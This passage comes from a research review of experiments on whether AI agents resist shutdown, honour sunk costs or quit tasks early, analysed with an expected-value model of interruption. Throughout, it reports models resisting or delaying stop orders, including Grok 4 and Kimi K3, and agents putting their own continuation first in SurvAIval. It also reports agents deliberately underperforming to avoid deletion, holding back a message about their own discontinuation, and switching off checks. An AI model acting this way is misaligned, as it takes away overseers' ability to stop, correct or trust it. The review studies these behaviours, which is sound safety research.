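If a model resists being stopped because it would lose something, it should have no reason to resist once it has nothing left to gain from the task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran the closest test of this in 2025, using its own version of the maths test. In the usual version, the stop came before the model could submit its answers, and in another it came afterwards. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately, in at least 1,000 runs of each version.

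| Situation | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Work unfinished, no instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Work unfinished, instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Work unfinished, shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Work already submitted, no priority stated | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run both when the stop came after submission and when the instructions gave shutdown clear priority (at least 500 runs each). Zero cases of resistance in 1,000 runs would make a true rate above about 0.3% unlikely, though it wouldn't prove that a model never resists.

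This pattern is expected if models are rewarded for completing tasks. It also suggests that these models weren't protecting a series of future tasks, because a stop between tasks would still have prevented the later ones.

The 7% figure makes Gemini look more resistant to being stopped than it was, because the DeepMind team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. In many of the runs counted as failures, Gemini tried to submit its answers early or save them. An agent that does this is raising S, the value after a stop, but isn't necessarily resisting the stop.

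A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated parts of both studies with o4-mini. With the original instruction in the system prompt, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Schlatter and colleagues' much larger sample. With DeepMind's clearer instructions, it didn't resist in any of 100 runs.

### Value, conflicting instructions or habit

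These results have at least three possible explanations. The model may weigh what it would lose by stopping. Its instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown may conflict, without making clear which takes priority. Or it may have a habit of finishing, because developers train reasoning models on problems graded automatically at the end, when an unfinished answer gets no reward.

All three explanations predict that the model will comply once it has submitted its work, so the test with the later stop can't distinguish between them. The test is evidence against a drive to survive for its own sake, because that drive would persist after the model submitted its last answer.

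The DeepMind team favours conflicting instructions as the explanation, because stating a clear priority removed the resistance without changing how much work was left. Gemini's written reasoning also showed confusion about the test's purpose. In 33% of the runs where it failed to comply, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. When Gemini was instructed in advance to allow the shutdown, it failed less often, but 89% of the failed runs included this speculation.

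But an agent that weighs gains against losses could also respond to clearer instructions. Suppose finishing is worth 100 to a model, while disobeying counts as a loss of 50 if the instruction is vague and 200 if it is emphatic. The model would resist the vague instruction and comply with the emphatic one. The results do rule out a model whose only goal is finishing, since it would ignore both instructions.

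Conflicting instructions also can't easily explain the behavior of Grok 4, which resisted in two thirds of trials even after being told that shutdown took priority over the task. A habit of finishing tasks might explain it. An independent researcher tested this idea on o4-mini and another OpenAI model by rewriting the instructions as a scored exercise, in which a model facing shutdown earned points only if the shutdown happened. Adding a warning that the model would never run again didn't noticeably raise resistance. In Schlatter and colleagues' tests, a similar warning modestly raised resistance in models that already resisted. A habit of finishing tasks therefore seems to explain more of the resistance than a wish to survive does, at least in the two OpenAI models, but the evidence is thin.

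A better test would keep the instructions the same and change how the model earns credit. For example, a task could have ten problems worth 100 points in total. If the model earns points only by answering all ten, it loses all 100 whether it is stopped after two problems or after eight. If it keeps ten points for each problem it solves, it loses 80 when stopped after two and 20 when stopped after eight. A model that weighs its losses should therefore resist late stops less than early ones, but only in the second version. If resistance came purely from conflicting instructions or a fixed habit, the change in credit should make little difference.

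Thorstad gives four reasons for caution about the maths test as evidence on catastrophic risk: the models weren't doing anything that could cause significant harm; it is a single study of a single task; most of the resistance came from Grok 4, a model with a poor safety reputation; and clearer instructions can remove the resistance. The first reason matters little for ordinary jobs. The second and third are somewhat weaker now because later experiments found failures to stop in other models and on many other tasks, though usually at much lower rates.

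### Stops at different points in a task

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, come closest to testing how resistance changes as work proceeds. They took 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three collections of software work. In each test, they replayed a recording up to one of ten randomly chosen points and inserted an order to stop. The model could check a digital signature to confirm the order was genuine. With seven models and six wordings of the order, this made 63,000 tests.

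Models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (repairs to existing software), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs done by typing commands) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. Grok 4.6, a successor of the model that caused the most trouble in the maths test, stayed at or below 0.4%. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.

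The table shows these rates at different points in the recording. A reply "citing unfinished work" either gave the task priority over the order or described the task as nearly finished.

| Failures to stop | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, all | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| SWE-bench, citing unfinished work | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Terminal-Bench, all | 4.0% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Terminal-Bench, citing unfinished work | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
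| SWE-chat, all | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| SWE-chat, citing unfinished work | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Only SWE-bench shows the rise we might expect from a completion reward. On Terminal-Bench, the late decline is largely due to Qwen, whose rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9% as it became less likely to call the order suspicious. But replies citing unfinished work also became less common after the middle of the recording, and suspicion can't account for that.

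The formulas predict only a small rise over such short tasks. If a repair takes an agent half an hour, the loss from a stop rises from 98.5 at the start to 100 at the end with the base numbers. A larger rise requires the agent to become more confident as it works. If its estimated chance of success rises from 50% at the start to 95% near the end, its loss rises from 49 to 95. Growing confidence might explain part of the increase on SWE-bench, but the position in a recording doesn't measure elapsed time or the work remaining.

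One of the six stop orders told the model that the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use its changes, which leaves little value in carrying on. This order had the lowest failure rate in all three collections, at 0.5%, 1.1% and 0.3%, compared with 0.6%, 1.7% and 2.7% for a plain request to stop. This fits an explanation based on forward-looking value, but the difference on SWE-bench is well within the margin of error, and the orders also differed in tone and stated source.

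Some models confirmed that an order to stop was genuine and still didn't stop. On SWE-chat, 61% of failures came after a successful signature check. Kimi K3 postponed one stop on the grounds that its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". An agent rewarded for completing its task has the most to lose at that point. However, stated reasons may not be the real ones, and the model gave no reason in more than half of the failures on SWE-bench.

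Models failed to stop much more often in earlier runs without the signature check. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed in 47.5% of these tests, and Fable 5, which never failed with the check in place, failed in 23.0%. The same two models were the hardest to stop with a fake order hidden in a file. Of 32 such orders, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26. A model that ignores an unverified order may therefore be guarding against impostors, in which case its failure to stop is weak evidence of how it values its task.

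*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared asking older models to withdraw before a simple server check with asking them to stop during one. Before starting, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials and GPT-4o in 15 of 20. Once they had run one or two commands of a longer check, neither stopped in any of 40 trials. In the 20 trials where the request arrived as an ordinary message, the models acknowledged it every time but still finished the check.

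Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, withdrawing in 55% of trials before starting the task and stopping in 80% once it was under way. This counts against reading the earlier pattern as a growing attachment to the task. The requests and tasks also differed between the two stages, so Munirathinam's results don't isolate the effect of progress.

An agent's ability to adjust to a new instruction can also depend on how far into the task the instruction arrives. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) reports tests in which users gave web-browsing agents new instructions 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through a task. Claude Opus 4.5 did best when the change came late, while smaller models did best when it came early. A weaker model that keeps working after a late stop order may therefore be having trouble adjusting to the new instruction, regardless of how much it would lose by stopping.

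None of these tests of progress measures how much an agent would give up to remove the risk of being stopped. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that persuaded its operator never to order a stop would count as fully compliant. Cullen and colleagues came closer to measuring this with the written questions they used to test neutral agents, because the models could sacrifice quality in advance to make an early shutdown less likely.

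### Does it matter whether resistance would work?

A calculating agent has no reason to resist being stopped if resisting can't succeed. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea at the UK AI Security Institute, on a wider range of behaviour than resistance to shutdown.

They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. Each workplace gave the model an opportunity for "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning an action that people would disapprove of. A model that sorted messages for a chief executive, for instance, could hold back one that recommended discontinuing it. The researchers varied twelve features of the situation independently and estimated how much each one changed the odds of such behaviour. (Doubling the odds takes a rate from 5% to about 10%, or from 33% to 50%.)

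Six of the features were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. They included a stated goal, a conflict between the model's goal and people's wishes, a threat to the model, and whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose. The other six were non-strategic and included instructions about good behaviour, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material. The two groups explained about equal shares of the behaviour.

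Goal conflict had one of the largest effects, and the more capable models were generally more sensitive to it. Whether the action would work had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences and responded more to prominent features of the story. If that is right, a formula based on expected gains will predict these models' behaviour poorly, even if it describes their incentives correctly.

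The researchers don't know whether the models understood which actions would work. The experiments often described goal conflicts over several paragraphs but indicated the chance of success more subtly, so a model that seemed to ignore this chance may have missed it. The large effect of goal conflict also has a partly innocent explanation. In one workplace, recent Claude models faced with a conflict often asked the user for clarification when they should have sent an urgent email, and this was scored as unsanctioned.

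*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested agents that had access to a forbidden shortcut. Making the shortcut more useful or indispensable for the task raised violations more than raising the stakes or threatening the agent's existence did. Violations were rare overall, and the tests produced no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. The result supports the view that models calculate, though they may respond to how much an action helps with the immediate task and pay less attention to whether hiding a message would change a decision. Neither this result nor the one on hiding messages concerns an agent deciding whether to accept a stop.

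Järviniemi and colleagues studied twelve features, but not task length or difficulty. The closest is the amount of irrelevant material, which makes a task larger without adding work. More irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's.

The absolute rates in such experiments are also weak evidence of how often models behave this way in everyday use, because the researchers adjusted the workplaces to produce unsanctioned behaviour. The first versions typically produced none, so the researchers changed them until some appeared. They tried each change on randomly chosen models and situations to avoid building in the effects they wanted to measure.

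### What newer models protect

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including several recent ones, in 142 scenarios where a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about itself. In one, an agent in a hospital pharmacy has to report its own faulty dose checks, knowing the report will get it shut down. Agents put their own continuation first, at least briefly, in 26.4% of 6,944 conversations. In 70% of those cases, the step the person needed never happened.

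Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also had some of the lowest rates, and they mostly objected openly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, at 64%, followed by Claude Haiku 5.5 at 61%. These figures include delays and protests, so they aren't comparable with those from the maths test. In 43% of Haiku's cases, for example, it handed the decision back to the person, which may be reasonable.

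Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the length of the task, but they varied two things that should change the loss from a stop. In 12 of the scenarios, self-preservation prevented the necessary step in 24% of conversations when the agent faced permanent deletion, and in 12% when it would continue in a restricted mode and keep its data. In the terms used here, restriction leaves the agent with a higher value after a stop, S, and so a smaller loss. The effect was 39 percentage points for Haiku 5.5 but close to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

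The other change was that others could reliably do the work if the agent was stopped. Originally, the fallback had about a 30% chance of covering it. An agent that values the finished work at 100, whoever does it, and is sure it could do the work itself would then expect to lose 70 by being stopped. After the change, it would lose roughly nothing, so if it cared only about the work and acted purely on this calculation, it would stop resisting altogether. Self-preservation still blocked the necessary step in 16% of conversations, down from 24%, and the cases in which agents cited the task fell from 12% of conversations to 6%.

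Replacing deletion with restriction cut the share of conversations in which agents resisted and cited their own fate from 10% to 3%, but the share in which they resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%. Securing the work reduced resistance that cited the task, but not resistance that cited the agent's own fate. This suggests that some agents respond to a threat to themselves and others to a threat to the task, although the reasons they give may not be the true ones.

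In paired scenarios, agents deliberately did badly on a knowledge test in 24% of conversations when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences. But agents asked to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted in only 10% of conversations when the memory held nothing important, compared with 54% when it held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. Zhang and colleagues counted keeping or copying the notes as resistance because the agents could have told the person about them instead. Overseers may therefore prevent as much resistance by making sure that a stop doesn't destroy anything valuable as by changing what happens to the agent.

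## Experiments on difficulty, giving up and persistence

The experiments in this section measure whether agents continue a task or quit, not whether they resist being stopped. They are still relevant to the incentive to avoid interruption, because an agent that is about to quit and has nothing else it wants to do loses nothing if an overseer stops it first. They also test an assumption behind all the formulas, that an agent decides whether to continue based on what is still to come.

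### Quitting when a task looks too big

In an August 2026 experiment, Qwen-3-Coder-30B, an open coding model, had to install a check in a small Python package and then commit its work. The check looks for type errors (places where a program uses the wrong kind of data) and blocks anyone from committing code that contains them. The package already contained 10, 51 or 258 of these errors, which the instructions told the model to fix. The experimenters ran the model 100 times with each number of errors.

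| Errors in the package | Runs that quit | Quitting runs that repaired nothing | Median steps before quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 56 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 | 20 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 | 17 |

The rise from 58 to 64 could easily be chance, but the rise to 76 probably isn't. The way the model quit changed much more than how often it quit. With ten errors it nearly always tried some repairs before quitting, and with 258 it almost never did. Cheating, such as switching the check off, wasn't detectably more common on the larger jobs, but the experiment could only have detected a change of about 19 percentage points or more.

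An agent that weighs expected reward against effort might also give up on the largest job. Suppose it repairs each error correctly 99% of the time, loses 0.1 points per repair, and receives 100 points only if every repair is right. Its expected score is then 89 for a job with ten errors, 55 for one with 51, and −18 for one with 258. If it instead received a share of the 100 points for each error it fixed, its expected score on the largest job would be 73.

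The experimenters tried this change too, though they promised the credit and never gave any. With 258 errors, one run in 100 began a repair and checked it when the promise was all-or-nothing credit, and 41 did when it was partial credit. None of those 41 finished, and 18 ran out of steps partway through.

With partial credit, an early stop could therefore reduce the reward in many more runs. Hourly rewards had the same effect at the start of the 50-hour job, but not near its end.

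The experiment covers a single model that doesn't reason before it acts. The model never worked out that each error took only about one line to fix, so it seems to have reacted to the raw error count. In some runs it may not have regarded itself as giving up, since one final message described the blocked commit as proof that the check worked. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished has no more reason to avoid interruption than one that has given up.

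### Quitting while there is more to gain

Recent agents also leave much of their time unused. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied runs on two benchmarks that grade an agent's work while it is in progress. On AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks, 66% of runs ended because the agent stopped, typically after about a third of its allotted time. On FrontierSWE, a set of long software tasks, 77% of runs ended before the deadline.

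The agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score. On AutoLab, 87% of those that stopped reported that the job was complete. To estimate how many points stopping lost them, Zheng and colleagues compared them with runs of the same model on the same task that had similar scores at that point but kept going. Those runs gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. The loss from stopping may be smaller than this, because the agents that continued may have had more promising ideas left to try.

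When an agent chose to quit, its behaviour fit the narrower goal of handing in something acceptable better than the goal of getting the highest possible score. An agent seeking the highest score would have had a reason to avoid being stopped at that point. Google DeepMind's test in the previous section also fits this reading, since Gemini complied with every stop order that came after it had submitted its answers.

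Zheng and colleagues also worked out that an agent that wants a higher score should continue as long as the chance of an improvement in the next step, multiplied by the expected size of that improvement, exceeds the cost of the step. In their data, a long spell without progress lowered the chance of an improvement but had no detectable effect on its size. The size depended on how far the run was behind the scores that other runs had reached.

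Suppose two runs have gone equally long without progress, and each has a 10% chance of improving in the next step, which carries a penalty of 0.5 points. One is far behind the best known score and would gain 12 points by improving, so the expected gain from another step is 1.2 points. The other is close to the best known score and would gain one point, so the expected gain is 0.1 points. Stopping loses expected value only in the first run, where the expected gain exceeds the penalty.

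### Sunk costs and remaining work

An agent at hour 40 of a 50-hour job may carry on because only ten hours remain, which makes the job worth 74.1 to it, or because quitting would waste the 40 hours it has already spent. A consistent agent considers only the remaining work, while one that honours sunk costs also considers the hours spent. Both motives usually grow together, so an agent that persists near the end of a job could be acting on either.

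An experiment can separate the effect of work already done from the effect of work remaining by varying the first and holding the second fixed. For example, one agent could do the first 40 hours of a job itself, while another takes over at that point. If both have the same ten hours left and the same reward, a forward-looking agent would behave identically in either position. Another experiment could hold the past work fixed and vary how much remains.

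*Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues, 2021) represents the bias as a penalty for quitting, equal to a constant b multiplied by the costs so far. If b is 0.5 and an agent has spent 40, the penalty for quitting is 20, so the agent continues even if doing so would lose it a further 15.

This agent's incentive to avoid interruption depends on whether the penalty also applies when someone else ends the job. If it does, the agent is 5 worse off when the overseer stops it. If the penalty applies only when the agent itself decides to quit, the agent gains 15, because the overseer has ended a bad job without triggering the penalty. An agent that persists because of sunk costs therefore doesn't necessarily resist interruption.

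Longer tasks give the bias more time to do damage, but only to some agents. Kawase and Nakayoshi (2026), in *Sequential Selling with Sunk Cost Bias*, consider someone who is selling a car, receives one offer a day and pays a daily cost until it is sold. A seller who expects the bias to disappear tomorrow keeps waiting for an offer that would make up for the costs so far. In the worst case, this seller loses

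b · c · (T − 1)(T − 2)/2

compared with an unbiased one, where c is the daily cost and T the number of days. With b and c both equal to 1, that is 55 over 12 days and 253 over 24. A seller who foresees how the bias will grow loses at most b · c · (T − 1), or 11 and 23. A seller who expects today's penalty to stay the same loses nothing, because it applies equally to selling now and selling later.

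### Do language models honour sunk costs?

The evidence is mixed, but the cleanest test found no sunk-cost effect. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B the classic sunk-cost problems and new ones about invented projects, both with and without naming the effect. Earlier spending makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue, but it made no difference to the model's choices. The same model did imitate the result of a famous conformity experiment, going along with a group's wrong answer in 83% of trials when the prompt named the experiment and in none when it didn't. However, models are trained on a lot of text that calls sunk costs a fallacy, so their answers to textbook questions may not show how they behave during their own work.

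Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, looked for escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. They ran 6,500 trials in four studies, all with OpenAI's o4-mini. In the first study, the model divided $20 million between two divisions of a company, one of which had received an earlier investment. When that division had done badly, the model gave it $4.65 million if the model had made the earlier choice itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. People usually give more when the earlier choice was theirs. However, when the model had made the earlier choice, it was also told that its job depended on sound judgment, so the two versions differed in more than who had made that choice.

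In the second study, the model advised an executive. It never endorsed putting more money into a failing division, which Barkett and colleagues interpret as rational. But it endorsed moving the money elsewhere only 13% of the time, compared with 86% when the division was successful. These rates are hard to reconcile with the model weighing future earnings.

The other two studies produced far more escalation. When two copies of the model decided together as equals, they escalated in 99% of trials, compared with 46% when one decided and the other advised. However, this study's reported figures conflict: the average share of money that went to one division is given as 49% overall, but the averages for the two groups would give 73%. In the last study, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, and it gave that division 69% of the budget on average. The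 executive also held stock options tied to the division and had a child's college fees to pay. These concern future money rather than past investment, so the result provides little evidence about sunk costs.

An experiment with search agents comes closer to ordinary agent work. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had models answer questions by searching a small collection of invented documents. Each of nine models began some trials with a record of ten searches along a dead end, and others with an equally long record of irrelevant searches. In both cases, the model could still search or open documents a total of 12 times, because the recorded searches didn't count toward that limit.

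Eight of the nine models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the dead end than after the irrelevant record. Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of trials after the irrelevant record and 23.5% after the dead end. For the other seven, the drop was between 4 and 17 percentage points, including 15 for Claude Opus 5. Describing the earlier work as the model's own rather than as a previous assistant's notes made no detectable difference. This is evidence against the idea that the models persisted because they were attached to their own investment. They may have been continuing a pattern, particularly since the prompt told them to carry on from where they had left off.

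*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) uses a fishing game that separates excess persistence from the value of being nearly finished. A player fills a net with one kind of animal (crab, octopus or fish) and scores a point when it is full. Each round brings new offers of all three, but switching to another animal empties the net. Suppose the net holds 33 animals and the offers stay at two crabs or six fish per round. A player with 25 crabs should stay with crab, because filling the net takes four more rounds, while starting over with fish would take six. A player with 15 crabs should switch to fish, because finishing with crab would take nine rounds.

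The researchers calculated the best choice in each round and scored how far players persisted beyond it, with zero as the ideal. The average score was 3.2 for people, 2.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first choice of animal in only ten of 40 games, and only once in each. These models persisted for longer than the value of the remaining work could justify, but we can't tell from the scores whether they were honouring sunk costs, reluctant to change or making arithmetic errors.

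### Whether more work is worth paying for

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* tested whether an agent stops when further spending is no longer worthwhile. Ramp sells software for controlling company spending, so its conclusion that spending decisions belong outside the agent suits its business. Ramp gave GPT-5.4 software repairs with a budget of 50,000 tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. If the agent reached the limit without approval for more, the run ended and the task failed.

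The limit was therefore an interruption the agent could see coming. In one version, the agent had a tool for requesting a larger budget but never used it in over 5,000 turns. This is some of the only evidence on how much work an agent will give up to remove the risk of interruption, and it suggests that this agent wouldn't give up even a moment's work. But the agent may just not have been paying attention to the budget. None of more than 14,000 messages from several families of models mentioned the running token count.

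When Ramp forced the agent to choose at the spending limit, the agent approved more spending 97% of the time if approval was the default and 79% of the time if the wording was neutral. An agent whose only goal was to finish would have approved every time, since refusing meant certain failure. The effect of the wording is further evidence that the agent wasn't calculating.

Ramp then had six models, including GPT-5.4 itself, decide whether unfinished runs should continue. Approving a run scored 1 if it went on to succeed and 0 if it failed, while refusing always scored 0.5, so a model should approve whenever the chance of success was above 50%. The models chose correctly in 49% to 67% of cases on a set where guessing would give 50%. When they were told each run's chance of success, they chose correctly every time. They could do the sums, then, but couldn't estimate the main quantity in the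 continuation value. (Ramp writes that four of the six approved almost every run. Its accuracy figures imply that all six approved between 53% and 59%.)

*BAGEN* (2026), which studied whether agents keep track of their budgets, found more favourable results. Ending a run as soon as the model predicted failure saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Agents may often carry on despite having some idea that a task is hopeless, so an observer who saw only their persistence would overestimate what they expected to gain.

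### Are failures on long tasks less consistent?

If agents' behaviour becomes more random on long tasks, a formula based on a stable goal will predict it less well. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic and its fellows programme, had models attempt the same questions at least 30 times each. They split the errors into bias, where a model goes wrong in the same way every time, and variance, where its results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share due to variance:

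error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

This share rose as the models reasoned longer and took more actions, in science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every attempt when asked about being disconnected. Longer reasoning usually indicates a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were right about as often, but their errors were more incoherent. Larger models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest.

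RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that this technical measure differs from what people normally mean by incoherence. In the software results, if an agent's code passes a certain test with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence equals p. By this measure, an agent that passes 90% of the time is 90% incoherent, and one that never passes is perfectly coherent. Neither figure shows whether the agent has a stable goal. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experiments don't settle the "Hot Mess" paper's broader conclusion that advanced AI is more likely to cause accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

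The random errors affect the incentive to avoid interruption mainly by raising the failure rate h, whether or not the agent's goal is stable. Because answers about disconnection vary, a few trials can't establish how a model will respond to a stop order.

### How often people interrupt agents

The base interruption rate of 0.02 per hour is an assumption, and people who use coding agents interactively interrupt them far more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted about 5% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), and experienced users interrupted about 9%. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes. If turns averaged five minutes, a 9% rate would mean about one interruption per hour of work, or about 50 times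 the base rate.

These interruptions are mostly much milder than a permanent stop. In 32% of them the user supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Such interruptions often help an agent that wants what its user wants, as in the off-switch game. On more complex tasks, users interrupted more often, and Claude stopped to ask for clarification even more often. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude also classified the data, which cover one company's product, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

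Even a brief interruption can do harm if the agent handles it badly. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tested models that were told to hurry, or given new information, while they were still reasoning. It reports two ways in which interruptions make answers worse, which it calls "panic" (in gpt-oss-120B, after the instruction to hurry) and "self-doubt" (after the new information). The earlier calculations treated a pause only as a delay. At hour 40, the agent would lose 9.2 from a ten-minute interruption that lowers its chance of success from 90% to 80%, compared with 7.7 from a ten-hour pause that leaves its chances unchanged.
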